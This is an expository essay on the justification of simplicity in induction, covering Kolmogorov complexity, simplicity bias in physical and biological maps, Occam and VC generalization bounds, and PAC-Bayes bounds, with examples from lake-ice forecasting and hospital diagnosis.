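On LessWrong, Ruthenis tried to show that a simple universe has orderly parts. He proposed describing the universe's high-level history first and then adding corrections for the details it leaves open, which saves bits when many low-level variables repeat the same information. After a commenter objected, Ruthenis conceded that a deterministic universe needs only one moment with a short description, and that every other moment could be chaotic without making the description of the universe any longer.

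Noise might change this. If random events keep entering the universe, a full description has to record them, and the commenter suggested that high-level patterns might then be common because they survive the noise. Ruthenis worked out a version without true randomness. Suppose the starting state consists of real numbers with infinitely many digits. As time passes, later digits begin to affect what happens, so describing a longer history takes more digits. If a complicated system forms, many fine details must have been right beforehand, and stating that the system forms might specify those digits more briefly than listing them would.

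The commenter found this possible but odd, because things usually evolve into a simple state by losing information. A later comment raised a problem that seems more serious. If our universe were simple because of its high-level patterns, it would be surprising that its fundamental laws are so simple too.

The result also depends on what one counts. The commenter proposed the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*, which separates structure from noise. To describe some data x, first describe a set S that contains x, then give the position of x within S. The total is

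K(S) + log₂|S| bits.

If this two-part description is as short as the best description of x, then S captures all the regularity in the data. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines the minimal statistic as the shortest program for such a set. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of astronomical data, where the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation belong to the first part and the measurement errors to the second. If we count only the first part, noise adds nothing to the length. But, as the commenter pointed out, a universe with simple laws and a completely random start then has a statistic that contains just the laws, so higher levels again don't shorten the description.

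This measure may not be able to separate structure from noise in real data. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that for any string likely to turn up in the physical world, the curve relating a model's complexity to its fit is flat, and that such two-part descriptions therefore need restrictions on the allowed models. Whoever chose those restrictions would be reintroducing an inductive bias of their own.

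The case for higher-level rules is stronger under measures that limit computation. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count a program's running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes an alternative that measures the structure an observer with limited computing power can learn. It excludes the output of chaotic systems and pseudorandom number generators, which looks random to such an observer even if a short program produced it. People who forecast lake ice also have limited computing power. A program that simulates every particle might be short, but nobody could run it, so forecasters would want the degree-day rule even if it didn't shorten the description of the universe.

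### Simple laws and complicated contents

In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2023) holds that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, other things being equal, but denies that they are in general more likely to be true. His example is a theory he calls GR+, which allows every spacetime that general relativity allows, plus a few random ones that violate Einstein's equation. No simple equation generates this collection, so GR+ is the more complicated theory. But GR+ is true whenever general relativity is true, so general relativity can't be the more probable of the two. Einstein's equation can still be more likely than GR+ to be a *law*.

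This problem arises for theories that leave some predictions open, because one such theory can include another as a special case. It doesn't arise for hypotheses that make a definite prediction for every input. Two different hypotheses of this kind must disagree on some input, so they can't both be true, and a prior can favour the shorter one without contradiction.

Chen argues that induction requires the universe to have simple laws, not uniform contents, so it isn't threatened by the great difference between conditions on Earth and those in the core of the Sun. He treats the simplicity principle as basic and offers no deeper justification for it. Accepting the principle gives no direct support to the degree-day rule, which nobody proposes as a fundamental law. A lake's freezing total depends on things like its depth, which are part of the universe's contents.

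### Leaving out the rest of the universe

A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply by applying the method to the lake's record alone instead of the whole universe. The log-loss bound still applies, and its size now depends only on the complexity of a rule for that record. Hutter shows how to compare theories that cover only part of what an observer sees, by adding the length of each theory to the length of a table listing everything that theory gets wrong or doesn't predict. If two theories are about planets, neither predicts the positions of cars, so the cars add the same number of bits to both totals and can be left out.

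When a rule gives probabilities, its total log loss replaces the table. Over 50 winters, the degree-day rule that is right nine times in ten loses about 23 bits, while always predicting 50% loses 50 bits. The degree-day rule therefore has the shorter total only if its description is less than 27 bits longer than that of the 50% rule, a difference of about three characters of ordinary text. It could stay within that limit in a language that already has words for lakes and temperatures, but probably not in a minimal one.

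This reply is sound, but it works just as well in a universe with no short description. The argument now depends entirely on whether the lake itself is simple, and that needs evidence other than the simplicity of the universe.

### What physics contributes

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, ask how neural networks of practical size can succeed when almost all functions would require impossibly large ones. They argue that physical processes have features that greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. As an example, they take a microphone recording made up of n air pressure readings and count the parameters needed to write down the logarithm of its probability. The table gives the counts for 1,000 readings.

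| Assumption added | Numbers needed | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No term multiplies more than two readings | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact (locality) | 2n | 2,000 |
| The same formula holds at all times (symmetry) | 3 | 3 |

The first assumption has some basis in physics. The corresponding formula for the standard model of particle physics multiplies at most four quantities together, and formulas for fluids and magnets multiply between two and four. Terms that multiply more quantities together also tend to become negligible when people observe only large-scale quantities.

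Lin and colleagues caution that discarding some of the variables in data generated by a very simple process usually leaves the rest with a quite complicated distribution. This caveat is especially important for parts of the world, because anyone who studies a lake, a patient or a photograph leaves out nearly all the variables. Lin and colleagues therefore claim only that low-order formulas are probably much more common than a naive prior would suggest.

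The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward agree that facts about the world help explain why networks succeed, but doubt that these facts make the functions simple. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), they argue that telling dogs from cats depends on correlations among many pixels at once, and that functions which compute these correlations are "likely to be quite complicated". They think the argument from physics needs a further step before it explains image recognition.

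An example from materials science helps show when discarding detail does no harm. The heat equation describes how heat spreads through a uniform material, using a single number for how easily it spreads. A block made of thin alternating layers, half conductor with a value of 9 and half insulator with a value of 1, is not uniform, but the equation can still describe it. Heat flows along the layers as if the block had a value of 5, the ordinary average, and across them as if it had a value of 1.8, the harmonic average. Knowing only how much of each material the block contains isn't enough to tell which value applies, but someone who measures the flow in the direction of interest can ignore the layers and use the equation with that one measured number. The degree-day rule has the same form, with one sum and one measured number per lake. This works when the omitted details affect the outcome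 only through a few stable quantities, which is true of many physical systems but not guaranteed for any particular one.

### Why simple outputs are common

A more general argument applies to any process that turns many possible inputs into fewer outputs. For example, an RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape. The sequence of units is the input, and the pattern of bonds is the output. The argument concerns which shapes are likely when the sequence is picked at random.

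*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a limit on the probability P(x) that a map f from inputs to outputs produces the output x. Let n be the size of the input space.

1. Given f and n, a short program can run f on every input and list all the outputs with their probabilities.
2. A standard coding method then assigns each output a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so that probable outputs get short codewords.
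3. The program and the codeword together describe x. The shortest description of x, given f and n, is therefore at most −log₂ P(x) bits plus a constant.

Rearranging the last step gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + c),

where K(x|f,n) is the length of that shortest description. This is the bound on parts and wholes again, with the list of outputs as the whole and the codeword as the location. A probable output is cheap to locate, so if the map itself is simple, the output must be simple too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proves a similar lemma by ranking outcomes from most to least probable. Under a simple distribution, only outcomes far down the ranking can be complex.

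Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃(x) based on data compression and use the approximate form

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

They estimate a from the number of outputs and their greatest complexity, and usually fit b to a small sample. They expect the formula to work if the map is simple and nonlinear, has many outputs and has far more inputs than outputs. The map must also not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to compression software.

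The program that prints all 1,000-bit strings doesn't contradict any of this. Each string has exactly one position in the list, so a random position makes all of them equally probable. RNA folding is different because enormous numbers of sequences fold into the same shape. For chains of 55 units there are about 10^33 sequences but only about 10^13 shapes, and fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of the sequences. The fitted value of a was 0.32, so an increase of 10 in estimated complexity lowers the ceiling on a shape's probability about ninefold. The formula also held in three quite different models:

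| Model | Output | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce |
|---|---|---|
| Daily biological clock, 15 varied parameters | Rise and fall of a chemical | 2% |
| Financial trading | Times above or below the usual price | 0.6% |
| Plant growth | Branching shape | 3% |

Dingle and colleagues give a counterexample that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a square grid of 1,024 random entries, each +1 or −1, and keeps only the signs of the results. Some outputs are far more probable than others, but the more probable ones aren't simpler, because the map is itself complex and its details determine which outputs are common. When they built the grid from shifted copies of a single row, the bias towards simplicity appeared only if that row was simple.

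These calculations use random inputs, while natural molecules have also evolved. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues compared the calculations with a database of natural RNA. Chains of 30 units have about 3 million possible shapes, but only 17,603 occurred in the database, and these tended to be simple. The correlation between a shape's frequency in nature and its frequency among random sequences was 0.71. For chains of 100 units, whose shapes they classified much more coarsely, the correlation was 0.92, though only 16 of those coarser shapes occurred.

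They also simulated the evolution of flat shapes made of 16 square tiles. The 17 most symmetrical shapes, out of 13 million possible ones, made up about 30% of the outcomes. Selection can't explain this bias toward symmetry, because every 16-tile shape was equally fit.

The newest test, *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026), sampled a billion sets of rules for how cubes stick together. The probability of a structure again fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to specify its assembly. Symmetry alone was not enough to make a structure probable. A rod of four cubes and a square of four cubes have the same overall symmetry in the paper's classification, but the rod needs substantially more information because its assembly can't reuse the same rules as effectively.

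The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) finds that outputs with probabilities far below this limit tend to come from unusually simple inputs. Complex outputs can also be more common in total than simple ones, since there may be many more of them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a map can satisfy the bound without favouring any outputs; the bound only restricts which ones a biased map can favour. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine which systems will show simplicity bias.

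Applying the bound to prediction takes a further step, because the bound is about which outputs are common, while a forecaster wants a simple rule connecting inputs to outputs. The step is to treat the rule itself as the output. In the biological clock, the inputs are physical constants and the output is the system's behaviour over time. For a lake, the inputs could be the depth, shape and surroundings of the basin, and the output could be its response to cold weather. If the physics connecting them is simple enough, and a great many different basins respond in nearly the same way, then the responses that most basins share should be simple. That is a plausible reason to expect something like a degree-day rule, but the published tests cover only molecules, tiles and computer models, and nobody has yet counted how many basins share each response.

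## Frequentist guarantees for simple rules

A hospital with 10,000 patient records can use frequentist statistics to work out how far to trust a simple diagnostic rule. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how the hospital obtained its records. It requires no assumption about what makes people ill, or about whether the disease or the universe has a short description.

### The Occam bound

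Suppose someone fixes a single rule before looking at any records. Its training error is the share of the m recorded cases it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Under the i.i.d. assumption, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the true error can exceed the training error:

P(true error > training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²).

For 10,000 cases, the right-hand side falls to 5% when ε is about 0.012. So if the rule is wrong on 10% of the records, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that it will be wrong on no more than 11.2% of future patients.

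Learners don't usually work this way. They look at the records and then pick a rule that fits, and among enough rules some will fit well by luck. The remedy is a guarantee that covers every rule at once. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*), so we can divide a total risk δ among the rules. Write the rules in a code fixed in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a rule of ℓ bits the share δ × 2^−ℓ. In any such code the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the code satisfies

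true error ≤ training error + √[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The square root is an allowance for luck, and it grows with the length of the rule. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence it comes to:

| Length of the rule | Allowance |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (the only rule considered) | 0.012 |
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |

A 100-bit rule that is wrong about 5% of the records therefore has a true error of at most about 11%. Even if a 10,000-bit rule fit every record, the bound would only guarantee a true error below 59%, which is no use for a yes-or-no question, since flipping a coin gives an error of 50%. This is reasonable, because 10,000 bits are enough to store the answer for each of the 10,000 patients.

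The guarantee is much weaker for small samples. With 50 winters of lake records, the allowance is 0.17 for a single rule fixed in advance and 0.49 for a 30-bit rule chosen from the data. Reducing the 30-bit rule's allowance to 0.1 would take about 1,200 winters of records.

The hospital can avoid the penalty for length by setting aside another 10,000 records and testing only its chosen rule on them. Because that rule is fixed before the test, its allowance is 0.012 however long it is. The Occam bound is for learners who use the same data to choose a rule and to judge it.

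### Why the bound suits parts of the world

The bound depends on the length ℓ of the rule, not on how complicated the rest of the universe is. It is the same whether the process that produces the cases is simple, enormously complicated or partly random. The rule also doesn't have to be true, so a rule about a disease can ignore most of its causes, as the degree-day rule ignores wind.

The bound also doesn't include the bits needed to locate a part within the whole. The hospital draws its cases from its own patients, so no program has to find them among everything else that exists. The code also doesn't have to define "temperature" in terms of particles. It only has to name functions of the recorded measurements, which makes descriptions of 100 bits realistic.

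All this depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Tom Sterkenburg's 2026 paper *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* observes that the assumption is already a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, and that experts disagree about how often it is realistic. It's doubtful for lakes, since winters change as the climate warms and one cold spell freezes many lakes at once. Some guarantees hold under weaker assumptions.

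### Measuring a whole class of rules

No code can assign a finite codeword to every rule of the form "the lake freezes once the total passes t", because t can be any real number. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a method that avoids this problem by counting how many different labelings a whole class of rules can produce.

Sterkenburg uses the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims through a narrow strait. A program has to decide which pictures show a sea bass, using the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture. These two values place each picture at a point in a square, and one possible rule is to draw a straight line across the square and classify every picture on one side as a sea bass.

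A class of rules *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class gives those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. The lake thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can't shatter two points. For example, no threshold predicts ice at 100 degree days and open water at 200. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0.

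Polynomial curves of higher degree have a higher VC dimension, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite VC dimension. However, the number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate a class's VC dimension. The sine waves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but they can shatter sets of any size, so their VC dimension is also infinite.

The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* connects VC dimension to reliability. For a class with finite VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every rule in the class differ by no more than

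c √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / m],

where c is a constant. The theorem also works in the other direction. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size guarantees a small gap for every rule and every possible source of data.

If this gap is ε, a learner that picks the rule with the lowest training error (*empirical risk minimization*) gets a true error within 2ε of the lowest in the class. This is because the chosen rule's true error is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's, and the best rule's training error is at most ε above its true error.

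### Letting the data choose the class

A small class comes with a small allowance but may contain no good rule, while a large one probably contains a good rule but comes with a large allowance. *Structural risk minimization*, also due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, leaves part of this choice to the data. The learner lines up a series of classes in advance, such as curves of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives class n a weight w_n, with the weights adding up to at most 1. After seeing the data, it picks the rule with the lowest total of

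training error + c √[(d_n + ln(1/w_n) + ln(1/δ)) / m],

where d_n is the VC dimension of class n. With equal weights for the classes it considers, the learner will prefer a quadratic curve to a straight line only if the curve lowers the training error by more than it raises the penalty. If every class contains just one rule and its weight is 2^−ℓ, the d_n term vanishes and the total is the Occam bound again, apart from the constant.

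### Sterkenburg's two arguments

These theorems don't tell anyone to prefer simplicity. Sterkenburg supplies the missing step with two "means-ends" arguments, which recommend simplicity as the means to a guarantee worth having. The one in his 2025 paper, which is also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, concerns the choice of a class before learning starts:

1. To guarantee that training error indicates true error, and that the learner finds nearly the best rule in its class, one must keep the class simple.
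2. One should aim for these guarantees.
3. So one should keep the class simple.

Premise 1 is the fundamental theorem, with VC dimension as the measure of simplicity. Premise 2 is easier to dispute. Anyone who cared only about the guarantees would choose a class containing a single rule and have nothing left to learn. Sterkenburg replies that people always have some knowledge of a problem beforehand, which limits how far they can sensibly shrink the class. He doesn't ask where that knowledge came from. Like many philosophers of science, he thinks the useful question is how to improve the beliefs we already have, not how to justify them from nothing.

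The guarantee is therefore relative to the class. It helps a learner find nearly the best straight line, but even the best one may be bad at recognising sea bass. The argument is also of little use when people don't know enough to pick a small class, as is usual when classifying photographs. Neural networks for such tasks have enough capacity to fit random labels.

The 2026 argument is for these broad classes:

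1. To have such guarantees for a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity during learning.
2. One should aim to have them for a complex class.
3. So one should trade fit for simplicity.

Sterkenburg admits that premise 1 is not quite a theorem. He proves that minimizing training error alone is not enough when the VC dimension is infinite. For any large sample size, he constructs a source that gives a third of its cases the wrong label. The learner fits some of these wrong labels, and with probability greater than 1 in 45, its true error is at least 1/48 above that of a good rule. But the proof doesn't rule out every alternative to structural risk minimization. *Cross-validation*, which repeatedly tests candidates on data held back from training, might be an exception.

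For premise 2, he borrows the idea of *luckiness*, meaning that a learner can gain a lot if its preferred rules turn out to be good and lose little if they don't. His example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. The table compares the allowance under structural risk minimization with the allowance for treating the largest class as a single block, both at 95% confidence.

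| Smallest class that contains the best rule | Allowance relative to the single block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The allowance is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes, and at worst it is 2% larger. But if the guarantee for the single block was already too weak to use, an unlucky learner still has no useful guarantee. Sterkenburg answers that the learner can probably tell when it has been unlucky. If it picks a rule from an early class, the allowance is small, so a low training error suggests the rule will do well on new data, and a high one is a reason to start again. If it picks a rule from a late class despite the penalty, the order of the classes was probably a poor match for the task.

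The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity always stand in for particular background facts. On his view, a preference for low-degree curves works where the processes being studied produce low-degree curves, so any general defense of that preference is circular. Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees are stronger when the order of the classes suits the task, but he thinks having an order makes sense even when we don't know that it suits the task. He quotes Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy is "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false.

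This seems right as a defence of having some order, but it gives no reason to prefer one order over another. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory can't show that ordering curves by degree is better than ordering them some other way.

### Few rules or simple rules?

The same problem affects the Occam bound. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), presents a rule of this kind as "a formal justification" of Occam's razor. But the derivation requires only that the code is fixed before anyone sees the data. If the code gives a very complicated rule a 5-bit codeword, that rule gets the small allowance of a 5-bit rule. Sterkenburg notes that the textbook later acknowledges that hypotheses don't differ inherently in how well they generalize.

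*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes a deliberately absurd learner that gets an excellent guarantee because it has few rules to choose from, even though hardly any of them are simple. All possible rules are numbered in order, and the learner can use only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. For p = 7 the number already has about 2.3 million binary digits, so most of these rules must be extremely long programs. With 10,000 examples, the learner has just 1,229 rules. The probability that at least one of them has a true error of 0.2% or more and still fits all 10,000 examples is at most about 1 in 400,000.

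A list with no pattern works just as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether "7 to the power of 7 to the 7th" is itself a short description. Suppose someone draws 1,024 functions at random from the 2^128 in the 7-input example and publishes the list. Nearly all of them take about 128 bits to describe in any ordinary language, but 10 bits are enough to give a function's position on the list. With 64 randomly drawn training cases, a learner restricted to this list has an allowance of 0.28, the same as one restricted to 1,024 short formulas.

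Short rules have small allowances because there are few short strings. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and called the role of simplicity in such results "only incidental". Kelly (2005) adds in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that the same reasoning would support always choosing a rule close to some very long rule.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned this into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). His target was a 1987 result by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth about "Occam algorithms", which assumes that some target rule labels the examples without error. Given m examples, an Occam algorithm quickly finds a rule that fits them all and whose length is at most

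ℓ^c × m^α,

where ℓ is the length of the target, c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. Because this limit grows more slowly than the number of examples, a bad rule becomes less and less likely to fit them all by luck. Herrmann replaced the simplest rules with an equal number of the most complex ones and proved a very similar guarantee. If the original theorem supports Occam's razor, he argues, then his own supports an "Anti-Occam's Razor", so neither theorem supports either principle.

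Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the two kinds of algorithm are not equivalent. There may be no most complex rules to choose, since a language can contain infinitely many descriptions of the same function. More importantly, an Occam algorithm's limit is never below the target's length, so the target is always among the candidates, whereas a collection of very complex rules need not include the target or anything close to it. Allowing every function whose description is longer than some length known to be below the target's would include it, but would also leave nearly all of the 2^(2^n) functions of n yes-or-no inputs as candidates, far too many for efficient learning.

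Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but thinks Herrmann's algorithms are well defined. He notes that they depend on the language used to write rules, but so do Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see that dependence as unavoidable, because the language also affects how hard learning is. For example, suppose the target is a fixed number of terms joined by "or", where each term is a set of conditions joined by "and". Finding a formula of the same form that fits the examples can be NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. A fast method does exist if the learner may instead use short "or" clauses joined by "and".

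Keinath-Esmail and Louis disagree with Herrmann, but they too conclude that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true. They defend simplicity as a practical way to organise a search. Complexity can't fall below zero, so a learner can start there and raise the complexity limit until some rule fits. They concede that any other discrete quantity with a lowest value would also work.

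A learner that works down any numbered list of rules will eventually reach the target if it is on the list. How many examples the learner needs depends on how far down the target is. Putting simpler rules first is therefore better than using another order only if the rules that work in practice tend to be simple, and the bound can't establish that.

VC dimension avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the rules are written down, so Sterkenburg considers it a more robust measure of simplicity. But it measures classes of rules rather than individual rules, and any class of 16 rules has a VC dimension of at most 4, however complicated the rules are.

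### Low error and rare samples

A training error can be trustworthy and still be high, as it was for the learner with 16 rules and coin-toss labels. With 10,000 such labels, we can be 95% confident that no 100-bit rule will have a training error below about 44%. Suppose the target in the 7-input example is "copy the third input". The list of short formulas contains a rule that makes no errors. The best of the 1,024 random functions will typically get about 30% of the 64 training cases wrong and about half of the unseen ones.

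So the bound supports the reliability claim but not the success claim. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist whom Sterkenburg quotes, wrote that such results give confidence only if "by good fortune" one of the chosen rules agrees with the data. On a particular task, however, the learner can tell from the data whether one does. A hospital that finds a 100-bit rule with a 5% training error has strong evidence that a short rule works for its patients, and it didn't have to assume so beforehand. The bound doesn't explain why short rules fit the data on so many tasks.

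The 95% is how often the bound holds across many possible samples, not the probability that it holds given the records the hospital has seen. Suppose the hospital knows that coin tosses decided the labels, and it finds a 100-bit rule with a training error of 40%. The bound would put the true error at no more than 46%, but the hospital knows that it is 50%. It has drawn one of the rare misleading samples, so the 95% is no longer relevant to what it should believe about the rule.

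Sterkenburg mentions two ways to bridge the gap. Ronald Fisher would reason that either the true error is close to the training error or something very unusual has happened, and that we can reasonably dismiss the second possibility. On Jerzy Neyman's approach, people who always act on such guarantees will go wrong at most 5% of the time. Sterkenburg doesn't choose between them and simply accepts that frequentist guarantees justify methods. Neyman's answer suits a hospital that trains hundreds of classifiers better than it suits someone with one lake and one set of records.

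The distinction between before and after seeing the data also explains why the code has to be fixed in advance. If someone sees the lake's record and then gives the elaborate weekday rule a one-bit codeword, the bound doesn't apply, because they would have chosen a different code for a different record.

### Fewest changes of mind

Shalizi's more basic complaint is that Occam's razor is about truth, while these bounds are about prediction. Kelly shares this complaint and offers a different defence of simplicity that is about finding the truth.

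He imagines a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, and the task is to work out how many it will emit. Nobody can be sure that the last one has appeared, but an inquirer who wants to reach the truth eventually has to settle on a number if no more arrive. An inquirer who follows Occam's razor always gives the number seen so far, and so changes answer at most once per particle.

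Suppose someone says "three" after only two particles have appeared. If nothing more appears for long enough, they have to go back to "two", or they will never reach the truth if two is correct. A third particle can then appear, and they would have to return to "three". After that, they can face every change that the cautious inquirer faces, and they have already made one that the cautious inquirer avoided. Kelly compares this to a lost driver who ignores directions to the motorway and has to make a U-turn before starting the journey home. The directions help every driver, even though the person giving them doesn't know where any of the drivers live.

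Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, give a precise guarantee for methods that prefer simple theories. They measure a theory's complexity, roughly, by how many times the data could force an inquirer to change answers before reaching it. They consider only methods that eventually reach the truth and never choose a theory the data have refuted. Under some conditions on the problem, the methods that minimise changes of mind in the worst case at each level of complexity are exactly those that choose a theory only when it is the uniquely simplest one left, and keep it for as long as it remains so. Choosing theories partly at random doesn't improve on this, although randomness helps in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

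Unlike the Occam bound, this argument doesn't need random sampling, and its measure of complexity comes from the question itself, so nobody can change it by inventing a new code. It also addresses questions about the effects of interventions, which the bound doesn't cover. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly point out that the number of ashtrays in an area may predict its cancer rate accurately, but a rule based on ashtrays would be badly wrong about the effect of banning them.

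But the theorem is about the worst case, and someone who guesses "three" just before the third particle appears loses nothing. It also sets no limit on how long the simplest theory can stay wrong. Kelly describes a problem of deciding which of two unknown averages are zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. A standard method that penalises extra parameters starts to select "both are zero" at around 200 observations. It stops selecting that answer at around 30,000, and selects the correct answer, that neither is zero, only with millions.

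Few parts of the world supply that much data, and often nobody is looking for the true theory anyway. A bound on the degree-day rule's errors might give someone a reason to use it, but an argument about reaching the truth does not. Kelly's argument does apply to the question of how many ice-free winters a lake will ever have. It supports the answer "none" until the first one occurs, even if the lake is about to stop freezing.

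## PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian model comparison

A capacity bound covers every rule in a class at once, so it is useless for a class that can fit anything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks form such a class in practice. As Wilson recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), convolutional networks, a standard design for images, generalize well when they learn from photographs with correct labels, but they also fit the same photographs with random labels. Researchers already knew that networks could represent such functions, but they were surprised that ordinary training found them.

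With ten equally common categories and random labels, any rule gets about 90% of new photographs wrong. A network that fits its random training labels perfectly therefore has a gap of about 90 percentage points between its training error and its true error. A bound for the whole class must allow a gap this large for every network in the class, including one trained on correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure meant to explain generalization must differ between the real labels and the random ones. VC dimension fails this test. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, can pass it because they depend on the hypotheses the learner ends up with rather than on all those it could have reached.

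### A bound on the average

The learner fixes a prior P over hypotheses before it sees the data, and ends with a new weighting Q. It makes each prediction by drawing a hypothesis at random according to Q. Q can be any weighting of the hypotheses. People often call it the posterior, but *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) warns against confusing it with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

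The *KL divergence* measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln[Q(h)/P(h)].

The divergence is zero if the two weightings are the same, and infinite if Q gives weight to a hypothesis that has no weight under P. Suppose Q is the prior restricted to some set of hypotheses and rescaled. If the set held a share p of the prior, each hypothesis in it has 1/p times its prior weight, so the divergence is ln(1/p). If the set contains only one rule, with an ℓ-bit codeword, p is 2^−ℓ and the divergence is ℓ ln 2.

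McAllester's bound, in the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give it, holds for m i.i.d. training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighting Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)],

where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. For a single ℓ-bit rule this is almost exactly the Occam bound. Spreading the weight makes it tighter. If a code gives each of 1,024 rules 10 bits and eight of them do equally well, a learner that picks among the eight at random pays for only 7 bits, since it doesn't matter which of them it gets.

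The proof is easiest for a similar bound by the mathematician Olivier Catoni, which Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, use for their analysis:

average true error ≤ average training error + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/t + t/8m.

Here t is any positive number chosen in advance. We write g(h) for the amount by which the true error of h exceeds its training error.

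1. For any one hypothesis, the inequality behind Hoeffding's shows that e^(t·g(h)), averaged over all possible training sets, is at most e^(t²/8m).
2. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit applies after averaging over P. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^(t·g(h)) over P is at most e^(t²/8m)/δ.
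3. For any Q, the average of t·g(h) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t·g(h)) over P. This step is the *change of measure*. It follows from the fact that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.
4. Putting the limit from step 2 into step 3 and dividing by t gives the bound.

The learner can choose Q after seeing the data because luck matters only in step 2, which involves the prior and not Q. Choosing t after seeing the data normally loosens the bound slightly, as in McAllester's version. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a newer bound that avoids this loosening.

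### When the training error is zero

The guarantee is much stronger if every hypothesis in Q fits all the training data. A hypothesis with true error R fits m independent cases with probability (1 − R)^m. Give each hypothesis that fits a score of 1/(1 − R)^m, and every other hypothesis a score of zero. Each hypothesis then has an expected score of at most 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ the prior's average score is at most 1/δ. A change of measure on the logarithm of the score gives

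average true error ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / m,

where p is the share of the prior held by all the hypotheses that fit, and Q is the prior cut down to them.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, and the hypotheses that fit all of them hold only 2^−1000 of the prior. Then ln(1/p) is about 693, and for 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3. The average true error is therefore below 696/10,000, or about 7%. The square-root bound gives a limit of about 19%.

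The number of hypotheses that share that weight of 2^−1000 makes no difference. One rule of 1,000 bits could have all of it, or 2^9000 rules of 10,000 bits each could share it. The Occam bound gives each of those long rules a useless allowance of 0.59, yet their average error is below 7%. Some of them may still be bad, because an average just below 7% allows up to a seventh of the weight to be on rules that are wrong half the time.

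The bound gives no useful guarantee with a uniform prior. If all 2^128 functions in the 7-input example have equal weight, each new training case rules out half of the remaining functions. After m different cases, p is 2^−m and the bound stays above ln 2, or 69%, which is worse than guessing. When coin tosses decide the labels, every prior has this problem on average, because any hypothesis fits m such labels with probability 2^−m. With real labels, a suitable prior can do much better, so the bound passes Zhang's test if someone can find such a prior.

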